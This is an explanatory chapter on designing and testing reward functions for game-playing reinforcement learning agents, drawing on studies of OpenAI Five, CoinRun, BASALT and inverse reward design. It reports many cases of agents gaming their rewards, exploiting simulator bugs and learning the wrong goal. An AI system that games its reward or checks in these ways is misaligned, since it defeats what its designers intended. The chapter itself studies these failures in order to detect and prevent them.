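A win gives each hero 5 points regardless of team spirit. With a team spirit of 0, a hero earns 0.006 points per gold, so a win is worth 5 / 0.006, or about 833 gold. With a team spirit of 1, the hero keeps only a fifth of the reward for its own gold, so a win is worth about 4,170 gold. These figures leave out the zero-sum correction and the reduction in the gold reward over time. After 45 minutes, the reduction alone makes a win worth about ten times as much gold.

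At the start of a game with no team spirit, a hero earning 400 gold a minute would collect as much reward in about two minutes as it would for winning. Winning therefore accounted for a small part of the reward the agent was trying to maximize. The agent still learned to win, presumably because a team that gets ahead in gold, experience and buildings usually wins.

The agents did at one stage develop a habit that earned more in the short term than in the long term. All five heroes stayed together on one of the three paths between the bases and fought whoever came, giving up the resources on the other two. The researchers then assigned heroes to paths and added the penalty of 0.15 per second for leaving them. Before the corrections, a hero lost as much reward in 33 seconds off its assigned path as a win earned. A later test found that the assignments had made little difference, so the penalty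 may have been unnecessary.

The agent could win more often without increasing this reward. While debugging, one team member accidentally found that setting a group of 128 learned parameters to zero made the agent win about 55% of its games against the unchanged version. The total reward stayed about the same, and the researchers believe this is why training had not found the improvement.

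## Testing a reward and finding the cause of a failure

The OpenAI Five team learned by accident that its agent could win more games without earning more reward. A designer can test for such mismatches deliberately, and the test that takes the fewest resources is run before any training.

### Ranking a few playthroughs by hand

The designer writes down a few possible playthroughs (trajectories) and adds up the reward that each would earn. If a worse playthrough earns more than a better one, the reward function has a flaw. In CoastRunners, comparing a playthrough that finishes the race with one that circles the lagoon until time runs out would have been enough to reveal the flaw.

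Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tested published reward functions for self-driving cars by comparing a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both returns for nine reward functions, and seven of those gave the crashing car the higher return.

The other two failed a stricter test that involves risk. Take a safe outcome B, a better outcome C and a worse outcome A, and write G for the return of each. The designer solves

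G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A)

for p, the chance of success at which the gamble and the safe choice are worth the same. In a game, B could be finishing a level now, C could be collecting a bonus first and then finishing, and A could be running out of time on the way to the bonus. If these earn 100, 110 and 20 points, p is 80/90, or about 89%. The best policy under this reward goes for the bonus whenever its chance of success is higher than that. A designer who wants the agent to be 99% sure has to cut the bonus from 10 points to about 0.8.

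By this measure, none of the nine driving rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, according to a rough estimate by Knox and colleagues. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes matter less.)

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the ranking test into a score. A person compares pairs of playthroughs, and the score measures how often the reward function agrees with the person's choices. If there are no ties, the score is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, so full agreement gives 1 and a reversed ranking gives −1.

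In one example, a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car. A person would probably prefer the parked car. These four options form six pairs, and the reward ranks only the risky car and the parked car in the wrong order, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The score weights all pairs equally, so a designer should also check which pairs are wrong.

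When 11 practitioners chose between pairs of finished reward functions for a small grid game, they picked the better one 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder study, in which 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. All of them could see the return of each playthrough, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on the rewards from these six touched down on the target in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other five. Because the groups were so small, the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, and the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

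A designer does not need many playthroughs, but they have to be varied. In the grid game, scores from 12 playthroughs closely tracked scores from 1,200. The playthroughs varied because they came from agents partly trained on different reward functions.

Another option is to write two simple programs, one that cheats and one that plays honestly, and compare their rewards. Osei did this for the cleaning robot before training it, using 20 random room layouts. A program that hid dirt under rugs had an average sensor reading of 24.0, and one that carried dirt to the bin had 23.9. The honest program delivered an average of 3.6 of the four patches of dirt to the bin, and the cheating one delivered none. Because the sensor reward was nearly the same for both, there was little reason to expect a trained agent to choose the bin.

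These tests can only catch a bad playthrough that somebody has thought of or recorded. An agent may find one that nobody considered, so the designer also needs to test during and after training.

### A measure of success that the agent never receives

A designer cannot detect reward hacking from the return alone, because the return rises whether the agent is learning the task or exploiting a loophole. The designer also needs a separate measure of success that is not used in training. For the diamond pickaxe task, this could be the percentage of episodes in which the agent makes the pickaxe. The measure is useful even if it is too rare or too slow to train on, as when a person scores 50 recordings a week.

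Many designers instead rely on trial and error. They train an agent, look at the result, adjust the reward and train again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. To find out what goes wrong, the researchers used a grid game called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. It cannot eat while thirsty, and has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Success is the number of steps, out of 200, at which the agent is not hungry.

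A reward function for this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 of these functions and ranked the functions by the agents' total success over all of training. Then they changed one training setting and ranked the functions again. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07 between the two rankings, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. With one reward function, agents avoided hunger for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

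Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. They call this problem overfitting. A designer tunes a reward until it works with one algorithm and its settings, and the reward may then work badly with others. The rankings count success throughout training, so they depend on how fast agents learn as well as how well the agents finally play. A low correlation therefore doesn't mean that the final policies differed as much as the rankings did.

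The researchers also gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that was correct at least in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a version that worked much better with at least one standard algorithm. With an algorithm called DDQN, one participant's discarded reward function led to about 138,000 successful steps, while its replacement led to about 1,000.

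Fifty-three percent of the participants submitted a reward function that was wrong for the task, so even a perfect learner would have played badly in some layouts. When food and water were close together, 83% of the reward functions were correct, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tests only on easy layouts can miss this kind of mistake.

The main cause was that participants rated how good each situation was without considering how rewards add up over an episode. One participant gave 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking seems reasonable.

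A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller grid. An agent at the food earns 1 per step instead of 0.3, but it gets thirsty after about ten steps, so it gains about 7 points by eating. It then has to walk nine steps back while hungry and thirsty, earning −1 per step instead of 0.3, so it loses about 12 points.

Almost all participants (97%) added intermediate rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the success measure alone. Booth and colleagues recommend that designers write one fixed reward that states the task and a second that they treat as a training setting, which they can tune along with the learning rate. They then use the fixed reward to judge every version of the tuned one.

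### Watching recorded play

A success measure can also be wrong. Counting victories would not have exposed the StarCraft agents that left their battles to the game's built-in AI, because the built-in AI's victories would have counted too. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers gave no intermediate rewards in these runs and discovered this only when they looked at the agents' behavior.

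A designer can learn a lot from watching a few recordings. If an agent uses a trick in 10% of its episodes, 30 randomly chosen recordings have a 96% chance of including at least one example. The designer should also watch the episodes with the highest returns, which are likely to include any successful exploit, and episodes with a high return but a poor result on the success measure.

Recordings from the end of training matter most, but a few from earlier stages help show when a habit began. A designer who saves copies of the agent during training can go back to one from before the habit appeared.

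### Training longer and with stronger agents

A reward that works for a weak agent may fail for a strong one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by writing nine proxy rewards for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the results with a second reward that represented the true objective. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation.

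More capable agents did worse on the true objective with five of the nine proxies. In four of these cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, and the agent's behavior changed at the same point.

In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted to keep the average journey short, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all cars. The agent controlled a car that was trying to join a highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp so that highway traffic could keep moving.

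Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If merging slows everyone to 20 meters per second, the average speed is 20. If the car on the ramp stops instead and the others drive at 24, the average is 9 × 24/10 = 21.6. The proxy improves by 8%, but the driver on the ramp never arrives. A designer who had tested this reward only with small networks would have seen the car merge normally.

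Training for longer can lower the true reward, as using a larger network can. One proxy reward for Riverraid penalized jerky movement too little. Agents trained on it got better at the true objective at first, then got worse as training continued. In other tests, giving agents finer control over a car or more accurate information about an epidemic also lowered the true reward, though only slightly in the epidemic test.

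Checking that a proxy correlates with the true objective across episodes is not enough to rule out a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between the two rewards in most of the cases they checked, even in fully trained agents that were exploiting the proxy. The proxy based on average speed was an exception. A correlation describes how the rewards vary across one agent's episodes, and a stronger agent may play in a way that those episodes do not include.

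The count of five failures depends partly on what the researchers chose as the true objective. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true objective was the cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, so the treatment cost more. Many people would prefer the lower risk despite the higher cost. The three failures in the traffic simulations are more convincing, because those proxies led to results that almost nobody would want.

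Stronger agents did not always do worse. When the researchers rewarded Riverraid agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew more skillfully and usually got higher game scores.

To apply this test, a designer can save the agent at regular intervals and plot the return and the success measure. If the return keeps rising while success falls, the agent has probably found a loophole. If success is hard to measure, the designer can compare the agent's actions with those of an older agent that people have checked. Pan and colleagues tried three automatic versions of this comparison. Each worked fairly well on some tasks but did little better than guessing on at least one.

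### Can a designer prove that a proxy is safe?

Passing all these tests does not guarantee that a reward has no loopholes, so a mathematical proof would be valuable. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed that such a proof is almost never possible if it has to cover every policy. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

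J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

where J is the expected return. In other words, an agent could switch from π′ to π, improve according to the proxy and get worse according to the true reward.

In the paper's example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy counts only the attic. One policy cleans the attic, and another cleans the bedroom and kitchen. The proxy is hackable because it ranks the first policy higher, 1 to 0, while the true reward ranks the second higher, 2 to 1.

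A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is hackable only if the robot can act at random. If the robot either always cleans a room or never does, the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders. With randomness, they can. Suppose policy A cleans only the attic, and policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The proxy gives A 1 point and B 0.5, while the true reward gives A 1 point and B 1.5.

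By the main theorem, when the agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

The proof is short if the agent can choose between two policies at random at the start of each episode. Suppose a proxy is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. The agent can play the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Its expected return under each reward rises steadily with λ, so any other policy has the same expected return as this mixture at some value of λ under the proxy and at some value under the true reward.

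If these values are 0.7 and 0.5, the mixture with λ = 0.6 scores lower than the other policy on the proxy but higher on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. For the proxy to be unhackable, the two values must be equal for every policy, so both rewards must rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that depend only on the current state, which is harder to prove.

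The problem remains even if we consider only policies that are close to the best under the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward always exists. But a neural network can represent a continuous range of policies, so this rarely helps in practice.

A designer who has the true reward can still rescale it or add potential-based shaping, but one who uses a proxy because nobody can write the true reward has no true reward to modify.

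An agent may not exploit its proxy even if the theorem counts that proxy as hackable. The only problem may be a policy with a low proxy reward and a very high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They accept that their definition may be too strict and recommend testing a trained policy before using it.

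*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) proposes a looser definition that compares the agent with a reference policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward when the reference policy is in control, but the best policy under the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the rewards it repairs are not hackable in this sense. The definition suggests a practical minimum for game designers. If an agent starts by imitating people, training it on the reward should not make it do worse on the success measure.

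### Finding the cause

An agent can behave badly even when its reward is good. Knox and colleagues suggest changing a recording of the bad behavior as little as possible so that the agent behaves well, then comparing the returns of the two versions. This comparison, together with one more observation, usually points to the cause.

| Which version earns more? | What else the designer sees | Likely cause | What to change |
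|---|---|---|---|
| The bad one | The agent plays within the intended rules of the game | The reward | The reward function |
| The bad one | The agent relies on a bug or a gap in the training software | The environment | The game or the software |
| The corrected one | The agent also plays badly in its training levels | Too little learning | The amount of training, the starting positions or the intermediate rewards |
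| The corrected one | The agent plays well in its training levels but not in new ones | Goal misgeneralization | The variety of training levels |

The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recover belong in the first row, because the game is designed to let shields regrow. A faulty detector also counts as a reward problem.

### Faults in the environment

OpenAI researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned rewards for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them, and the hiders got a head start. As Dharna and colleagues describe, the first version of the world had no outer boundary, which let the hiders pick up a wall and run backward forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers.

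The researchers enclosed the play area and added a penalty for leaving it. The agents then learned strategies the researchers had hoped for, such as blocking doorways with boxes and using ramps to get over walls. They also exploited faults in the simulator's physics. Seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. Hiders learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that sent them through the outer wall.

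In each case the reward measured the right thing. The hiders were in fact hidden, and the surfing seekers did find them. The researchers disliked the method, which they had assumed was impossible.

Pan and colleagues found a similar bug in Riverraid. Some agents stopped their plane at the start of a level while the game kept running, so they earned the survival reward without flying.

The line between a reward problem and an environment problem is not sharp, because a designer can often fix the same failure by changing either the reward or the environment. In the StarCraft case, the researchers changed the boundary rule, but they could also have subtracted reward whenever the built-in AI took over. Dharna and colleagues say that they would then have classed the case as a faulty reward. Changing the environment is usually safer because it makes the trick impossible, whereas a penalty only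 reduces the reward the agent gets from the trick and has to be large enough to make the trick not worth using.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the normal game, the coin is always at the right end of the level. Researchers trained an agent with a reward for reaching the coin, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

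This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that earns the same reward as the intended one in training but leads to different behavior in new situations. In the training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" always led to the same return, so no test on those levels could have told the two goals apart. The reward function was still correct in the new levels, where picking up the coin would have earned more than running past it.

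When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent ran past it only about a third as often. However, agents trained with more randomly placed coins also died or got stuck more often, perhaps because their task was harder to learn.

The same researchers found this problem in other games. In one maze game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow gem. When they then offered it a yellow star and a red gem, it nearly always went to the star.

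A designer can test for goal misgeneralization by listing the features that always accompany success in training, such as a place, a color or an order of events, and building test levels that separate those features from the goal. If a Minecraft agent has always found diamonds near lava, for example, a useful test would be a world with diamonds in one direction and lava in another.

### Does an agent pursue its reward?

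CoinRun is relevant to a wider dispute about what a reward function does. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that people should stop describing a reward or loss function as if it "represented" a goal. During training, the reward is a number that the algorithm uses to adjust the agent's network, strengthening whatever processes in it led to rewarded actions. This may produce an agent that looks for coins, one that runs to the right or one that tries to get a high reward, and the reward function alone does not determine which.

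Turner therefore thinks it is unclear what it means for a reward to be "aligned" with a goal. He would prefer designers to describe how they want the agent to think and act, and then explain why their training method should produce such an agent. Anyone writing this explanation for CoinRun would have had to say why the agent should learn to pursue the coin rather than the end of the level, and might have noticed that the training levels did not distinguish between the two.

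The best reply to Turner's argument is that the content of the reward still matters a great deal. Given enough time, training tends to correct behavior that earns little reward, so it helps to know whether bad behavior would earn a lot. An agent selected for high reward on a wide range of levels is also likely to earn high reward on similar ones. Training could also produce an agent that deliberately reasons about how to get reward, which the argument does not rule out.

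Other researchers defend the distinction between a wrong reward and a wrong goal because it helps a designer choose a repair. If a reward function already rewards exactly the behavior the designer wants, replacing it with one that sometimes rewards something else can only make matters worse. Turner doesn't object to asking which actions the reward favors, but he would say that the reward function "rewards bad behavior in these situations", which is more informative than calling it misaligned.

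The two sides would give a game designer much the same advice about testing, but they disagree about how far a correct reward ensures that the agent learns the right goal. The experiments support Turner in that the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, but the same reward worked much better once the levels were more varied, which supports the reply.

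## When no game variable records the wanted result

CoinRun's reward was easy to write because the game records when a player touches the coin. Minecraft has no variable that records whether a player has built a good house. The four tasks in the BASALT competition include building a house in a village and making a scenic waterfall, both devised by Shah, Wild and colleagues.

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) gives the full instructions for the house-building task. The player starts in or near a village with a stock of building materials and has 12 minutes. The house must match the style of the village and stand in an appropriate place, such as beside the path. The organizers prefer slight variations over an exact copy of another house. The player may reshape the ground but must not damage houses or farms, take animals from their pens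 or attack villagers. At the end, the player turns around slowly to show the walls and roof.

### Four rules for a village house

The following rules are a constructed example. Nobody has trained an agent on them, but a designer can find the flaw in each rule without training one.

**Blocks placed.** The agent earns 1 point for each block it places, up to 180. The easiest way to earn all 180 is to lay a row of dirt. Rewarding right clicks would be even worse, because other actions, such as opening a chest, also take a right click. In *BEDD*, a dataset of BASALT recordings and judgments, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) use right clicks as a rough measure of blocks placed and report around 180 clicks for a house. They warn against training on such measures because an agent can easily exploit them.

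A designer who wants an enclosed space with a door can give the agent 100 points for being inside one. A program can check for this by searching outward from the agent's position through connected empty spaces. The room is closed if the search can't get outdoors without passing through a door. The easiest way to earn the points is to walk into somebody else's house. If the designer counts only rooms that the agent built, the agent can build a closet just big enough to stand in, which takes seven blocks and a door.

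**Matching materials.** The room must now have a floor of at least 3 × 3 squares, and its blocks must be of the kinds that the village houses use. A windowless box with a flat roof passes with 31 blocks and a door, even in the middle of a wheat field. The agent can leave out the four corner columns because the program spreads only through the faces of blocks, not diagonally.

A penalty for changed village blocks subtracts 10 points for each block that differs from its original state at the end. The agent can avoid the penalty by putting the same box far outside the village. If it stays in the village, it can still kill the villagers and lead the animals away, because neither changes a block.

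The designer could also require windows, a sloped roof and a maximum distance from the path. With enough conditions, the rule would describe one particular house, and the agent would have little left to decide. But that house would look out of place in a village with a different style.

### Taste and context

The rules fail partly because they don't measure whether the house looks good. Hervé and Salge (2021), in *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation*, tested whether simple measurements could predict such judgments. They ran ten programs that build Minecraft settlements, each at up to 20 locations, and compared 14 measurements of the results with scores that human juries had given the programs in a competition.

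The share of useful blocks, such as beds and chests, correlated at 0.85 with the jury's score for how functional the settlements were. The number of different block types correlated at 0.81 with the score for how well a settlement told a story. But no measurement had a statistically significant correlation with the scores for appearance or for fitting the landscape. The share of decorative blocks, which the researchers had chosen to capture appearance, correlated at only 0.32 with the appearance score.

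This evidence is weak because, with ten programs, even a fairly strong relationship can miss the threshold for significance, and among 70 correlations a few may look strong by chance. The share of food-related blocks had a correlation of 0.71 with appearance, more than twice that of decorative blocks. Perhaps the programmers who included crops also designed better buildings. An agent rewarded for food-related blocks could fill the village with crops without improving its appearance.

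The same block can also be right in one village and wrong in another. A designer could list materials for each type of village, but a suitable location also depends on the paths, slopes and buildings nearby. A reward for similarity to the neighboring houses would give the highest score to an exact copy, but the organizers wanted some variation.

### Things the agent should leave alone

The penalty for changed blocks is meant to prevent side effects, which are harmful changes that the task doesn't require. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains that designers often reward an agent for doing a task when they want it to do the task within common-sense limits. In a village, those limits cover crops, animals, paths, villagers and things the designer didn't think of. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a test environment for side effects, notes that they tend to be too numerous to list.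 Its tests therefore measure effects that aren't part of the agent's reward, since an agent could easily learn to avoid a few effects that the reward explicitly penalizes.

A designer can penalize every change to the world instead of listing harms. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes three difficult choices in this approach: what to compare the world with, how to measure the difference, and how large to make the penalty.

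Suppose the designer penalizes the agent for differences between the village and its state at the start. The agent would lose points when farmers harvest crops, even though it didn't cause the change, and could avoid this by locking the farmers in their homes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that such an agent would resist natural changes and the actions of others.

The designer could instead compare the village with what it would have looked like if the agent had done nothing. The agent would then receive no penalty for the farmers' harvest. But *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out that an agent with this penalty may avoid its task, or complete the task and then undo its effects. For example, it might collect the reward for the house and then tear the house down before the final comparison.

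If the difference is measured by a simple count of changed blocks, a hole in somebody's roof is penalized like a leveled patch of grass, which the instructions allow. The size of the penalty is also hard to set. Suppose a finished house earns 100 points and contains 120 blocks. At 1 point per changed block, building it has a return of −20, so the agent gets a higher return by standing still. At 0.1 points, the house has a return of 88, but knocking ten blocks out of a neighbor's wall reduces the return by only 1 point, so the agent would do that whenever it made the house slightly easier to finish.

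An agent that stands still can also score well on avoiding harm when people are the judges. Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to do badly on every question the BASALT judges answered except which player harmed the village least.

### How BASALT judges an agent

The BASALT organizers gave the teams no reward function and asked people to judge the results. Besides the house, there are three shorter tasks:

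- **Cave:** find a natural cave within three minutes, without digging down from the surface.
- **Waterfall:** make a beautiful waterfall in the mountains and take a scenic picture of it within five minutes. The game has no camera, so the view at the end of the episode serves as the picture.
- **Animal pen:** build a pen with a gate next to a village house and get at least two animals of the same kind into it, within five minutes and without harming the village.

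A judge watches two videos of different players attempting the task in the same world, and decides which player did better or calls a draw. In 2022, judges also had to justify each choice in writing. For the house task, they answered separate questions about harm to the village, the location, the choice of blocks, the style and the appearance of the house. The judges were crowd workers who had passed a quiz about Minecraft.

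The organizers then use TrueSkill, as OpenAI did for its Dota 2 agents, to estimate each player's skill from these comparisons. For each task, they subtract the average rating from each player's rating, then divide by the spread of the ratings if it is at least 1. A player's final score is the average of these results over the four tasks. A score of 0 is therefore average for that group of players, and scores from different years aren't comparable.

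The 2022 ranking used 3,049 comparisons, which took 273 hours and cost $14,849, or nearly $5 each. At that price, pairing up the 1.3 million episodes of the diamond pickaxe training and judging each pair once would cost about $3.2 million.

Other projects also use human judges when a game gives no clear signal of success. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), typically five people who knew the game well rated each video of the agent. They marked an attempt as a failure if the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it completed the task afterward. A detector that checked only the final result would have counted those completed attempts as successes.

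### The competition results

In the first competition, the top three teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, according to *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022). A baseline the organizers trained to imitate human recordings scored −0.21. Teams made little progress on the house task, where every entry scored between −0.12 and 0.18. Judges in 2021 called 80% of comparisons a draw.

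The third-place team, NotYourRL, trained a reward model to predict which of two clips was better. To save time, the team used a program instead of people to compare the clips. The program always ranked human play above the agent's, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model was right more than 80% of the time in all four tasks, but training on its rewards didn't visibly improve the agent's behavior, so the team left it out of its entry. A model can learn to recognize human play from such labels without learning what makes a good house.

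In 2022, teams could start from the Minecraft agent that Baker and colleagues had trained on online videos, so their agents could already move around the world. These are some of the scores:

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (winner) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
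| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp combined hand-written scripts with networks that recognized things on the screen. For the house, a network trained on 10,000 labeled images detected flat ground. A script then tested the spot by moving the agent around and checking how the picture changed. If necessary, it dug or placed blocks to level the ground. Other scripts built the pillars, walls and door, using straight lines in the image to keep the agent facing the right way. The programmers had decided in advance what a good house looked like, so the agent didn't need a reward for the house's appearance.

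UniTeam's agent searched the recordings of human play for the situation most like its own and copied the actions that followed. When its situation and the recorded one became too different, it searched again.

KAIROS and KABasalt used reward models based on human preferences. Both scored slightly below the imitation baseline on average, but slightly above it on the house-building task. These gaps are too small to mean much. The top three in 2021 were about as close together, and Shah, Wang and colleagues thought that another round of judging could have changed their order.

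KAIROS had won the 2021 competition with a different approach that combined hand-written behaviors, a movement policy learned by imitation and a network trained on about 82,000 labeled images. The team's fall in the ranking is weak evidence that hand-written behavior is better for these tasks, because the rules left little room for learning from preferences. For the final ranking, the organizers retrained each finalist's agents for all four tasks, using a total of at most four days on one older graphics card and ten hours of human feedback. At the judges' pace of about five minutes per comparison, ten hours is enough for fewer than 120 comparisons, or about 30 per task. People can compare short clips faster, but even several hundred comparisons would be few for learning to judge houses in many kinds of village.

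Reinforcement learning also needs far more play than four days on that hardware allow. The diamond pickaxe agent had about 25 years of play. KABasalt also spent much of its effort getting incompatible software to work together. The 2022 scores show that scripts were the best choice under these limits, but they are weak evidence of what learned rewards could achieve with more feedback and computing power.

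A better reward might not have been enough for the house task. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) examined the imitation baseline's attempts and found that its short memory kept it from carrying out long plans. An agent with this limit will struggle to finish a house under any reward, because it forgets where it put the first wall.

The organizers faced a reward design problem too, because they wanted research on learning from human feedback but the ranking measured only how well agents did the tasks. Milani and colleagues report that the organizers allowed any method and gave separate prizes for research, two of which went to KAIROS and KABasalt.

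### Results in 2026

In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues compared their video-based agent, Mirror, with earlier methods on the same four tasks. GoUp's scripts built the village house in 91% of attempts and people built it in 100%, but every learned method in the comparison scored 0%. The learned methods also scored 0% on the animal pen, where GoUp scored 18%. Each method played in only 11 worlds, so GoUp succeeded ten times on the house and twice on the pen.

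Recordings of human players' key presses didn't help Mirror with either task. The length of the house task may be part of the reason, since people spent about six and a half minutes on it in the BASALT recordings. But they needed only about two minutes for the pen, so length can't be the whole explanation.

Ryu and colleagues replaced the human judges with fixed criteria to make results easier to compare. A waterfall counts as a success if the player places the water and has the waterfall in view at the end, so a dull waterfall counts as much as a beautiful one. These criteria leave out much of what was judged in 2022, when GoUp made waterfalls at a rate close to that of the human players but did poorly on the location and the picture.

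The house task shows a similar gap between success rate and judges' scores. GoUp's scripts built a house 91% of the time, close to the human rate, but the 2022 judges clearly preferred the two people's houses, scoring them 2.28 and 2.34 compared with 1.11 for GoUp's.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer who can't write a complete reward can still write an incomplete one and have the agent treat it with caution. Shah, Wild and colleagues argue that the basic problem is treating a reward function as the definition of correct behavior in every situation, when it is only evidence of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) expresses this idea as a calculation.

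The method assumes that the designer wrote the reward with certain training environments in mind and checked that it led to good behavior there. The agent knows what those environments were. If they contained no crops, the agent can't tell from the lack of a penalty for trampling crops whether the designer minds.

#### The inference step

The method describes behavior by a list of features, such as the number of houses built and fields destroyed. A reward function gives each feature a weight, and the total reward is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Let w be a possible set of intended weights and w̃ the weights that the designer wrote. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behavior that w̃ produces in the training environment. The probability that w is what the designer intended is then

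P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the agent sees the written reward. w·φ̃ is how good the training behavior would be if w were the intended reward. β measures how reliably the designer chooses good rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so that a candidate doesn't look likely just because it gives high values to all behavior.

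Take a small, made-up example. In the training villages, which have no fields, the designer can write a reward that makes the agent build a house or one that makes it do nothing. The designer writes the first. Suppose there are three equally likely candidates for the intended reward:

- **A:** 2 points for a house, and nothing for destroying a field
- **B:** 2 points for a house, and −5 for destroying a field
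- **C:** −2 points for a house, and nothing for destroying a field

With β set to 1, a designer who intended A would write the house-building reward with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. The probability is also 88% for B, because fields play no role in training, and 12% for C. Dividing each of these by the sum of all three gives A and B a probability of about 47% each and C about 6%. The agent now has good evidence that the designer wants a house, but no evidence about whether fields matter.

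#### Choosing a cautious plan

The agent must then act under this uncertainty in a new village that has a field. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of likely rewards and have the agent choose the plan whose worst result across the sample is best.

Rewards need a reference point for this to work. In the example, doing nothing is worth 0 under all three candidates, while building a house is worth −2 under C, so an agent that looks only at the worst case would do nothing. The researchers got the best results by comparing each plan with the behavior from training, judged by the same candidate reward:

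| Plan | Value under A | Value under B | Value under C | Worst case | Worst case compared with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build on the field | 2 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Build beside the field | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

With this comparison, the agent builds beside the field. An agent that took the written reward literally would rate the two building sites equally.

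#### The Lavaland experiment

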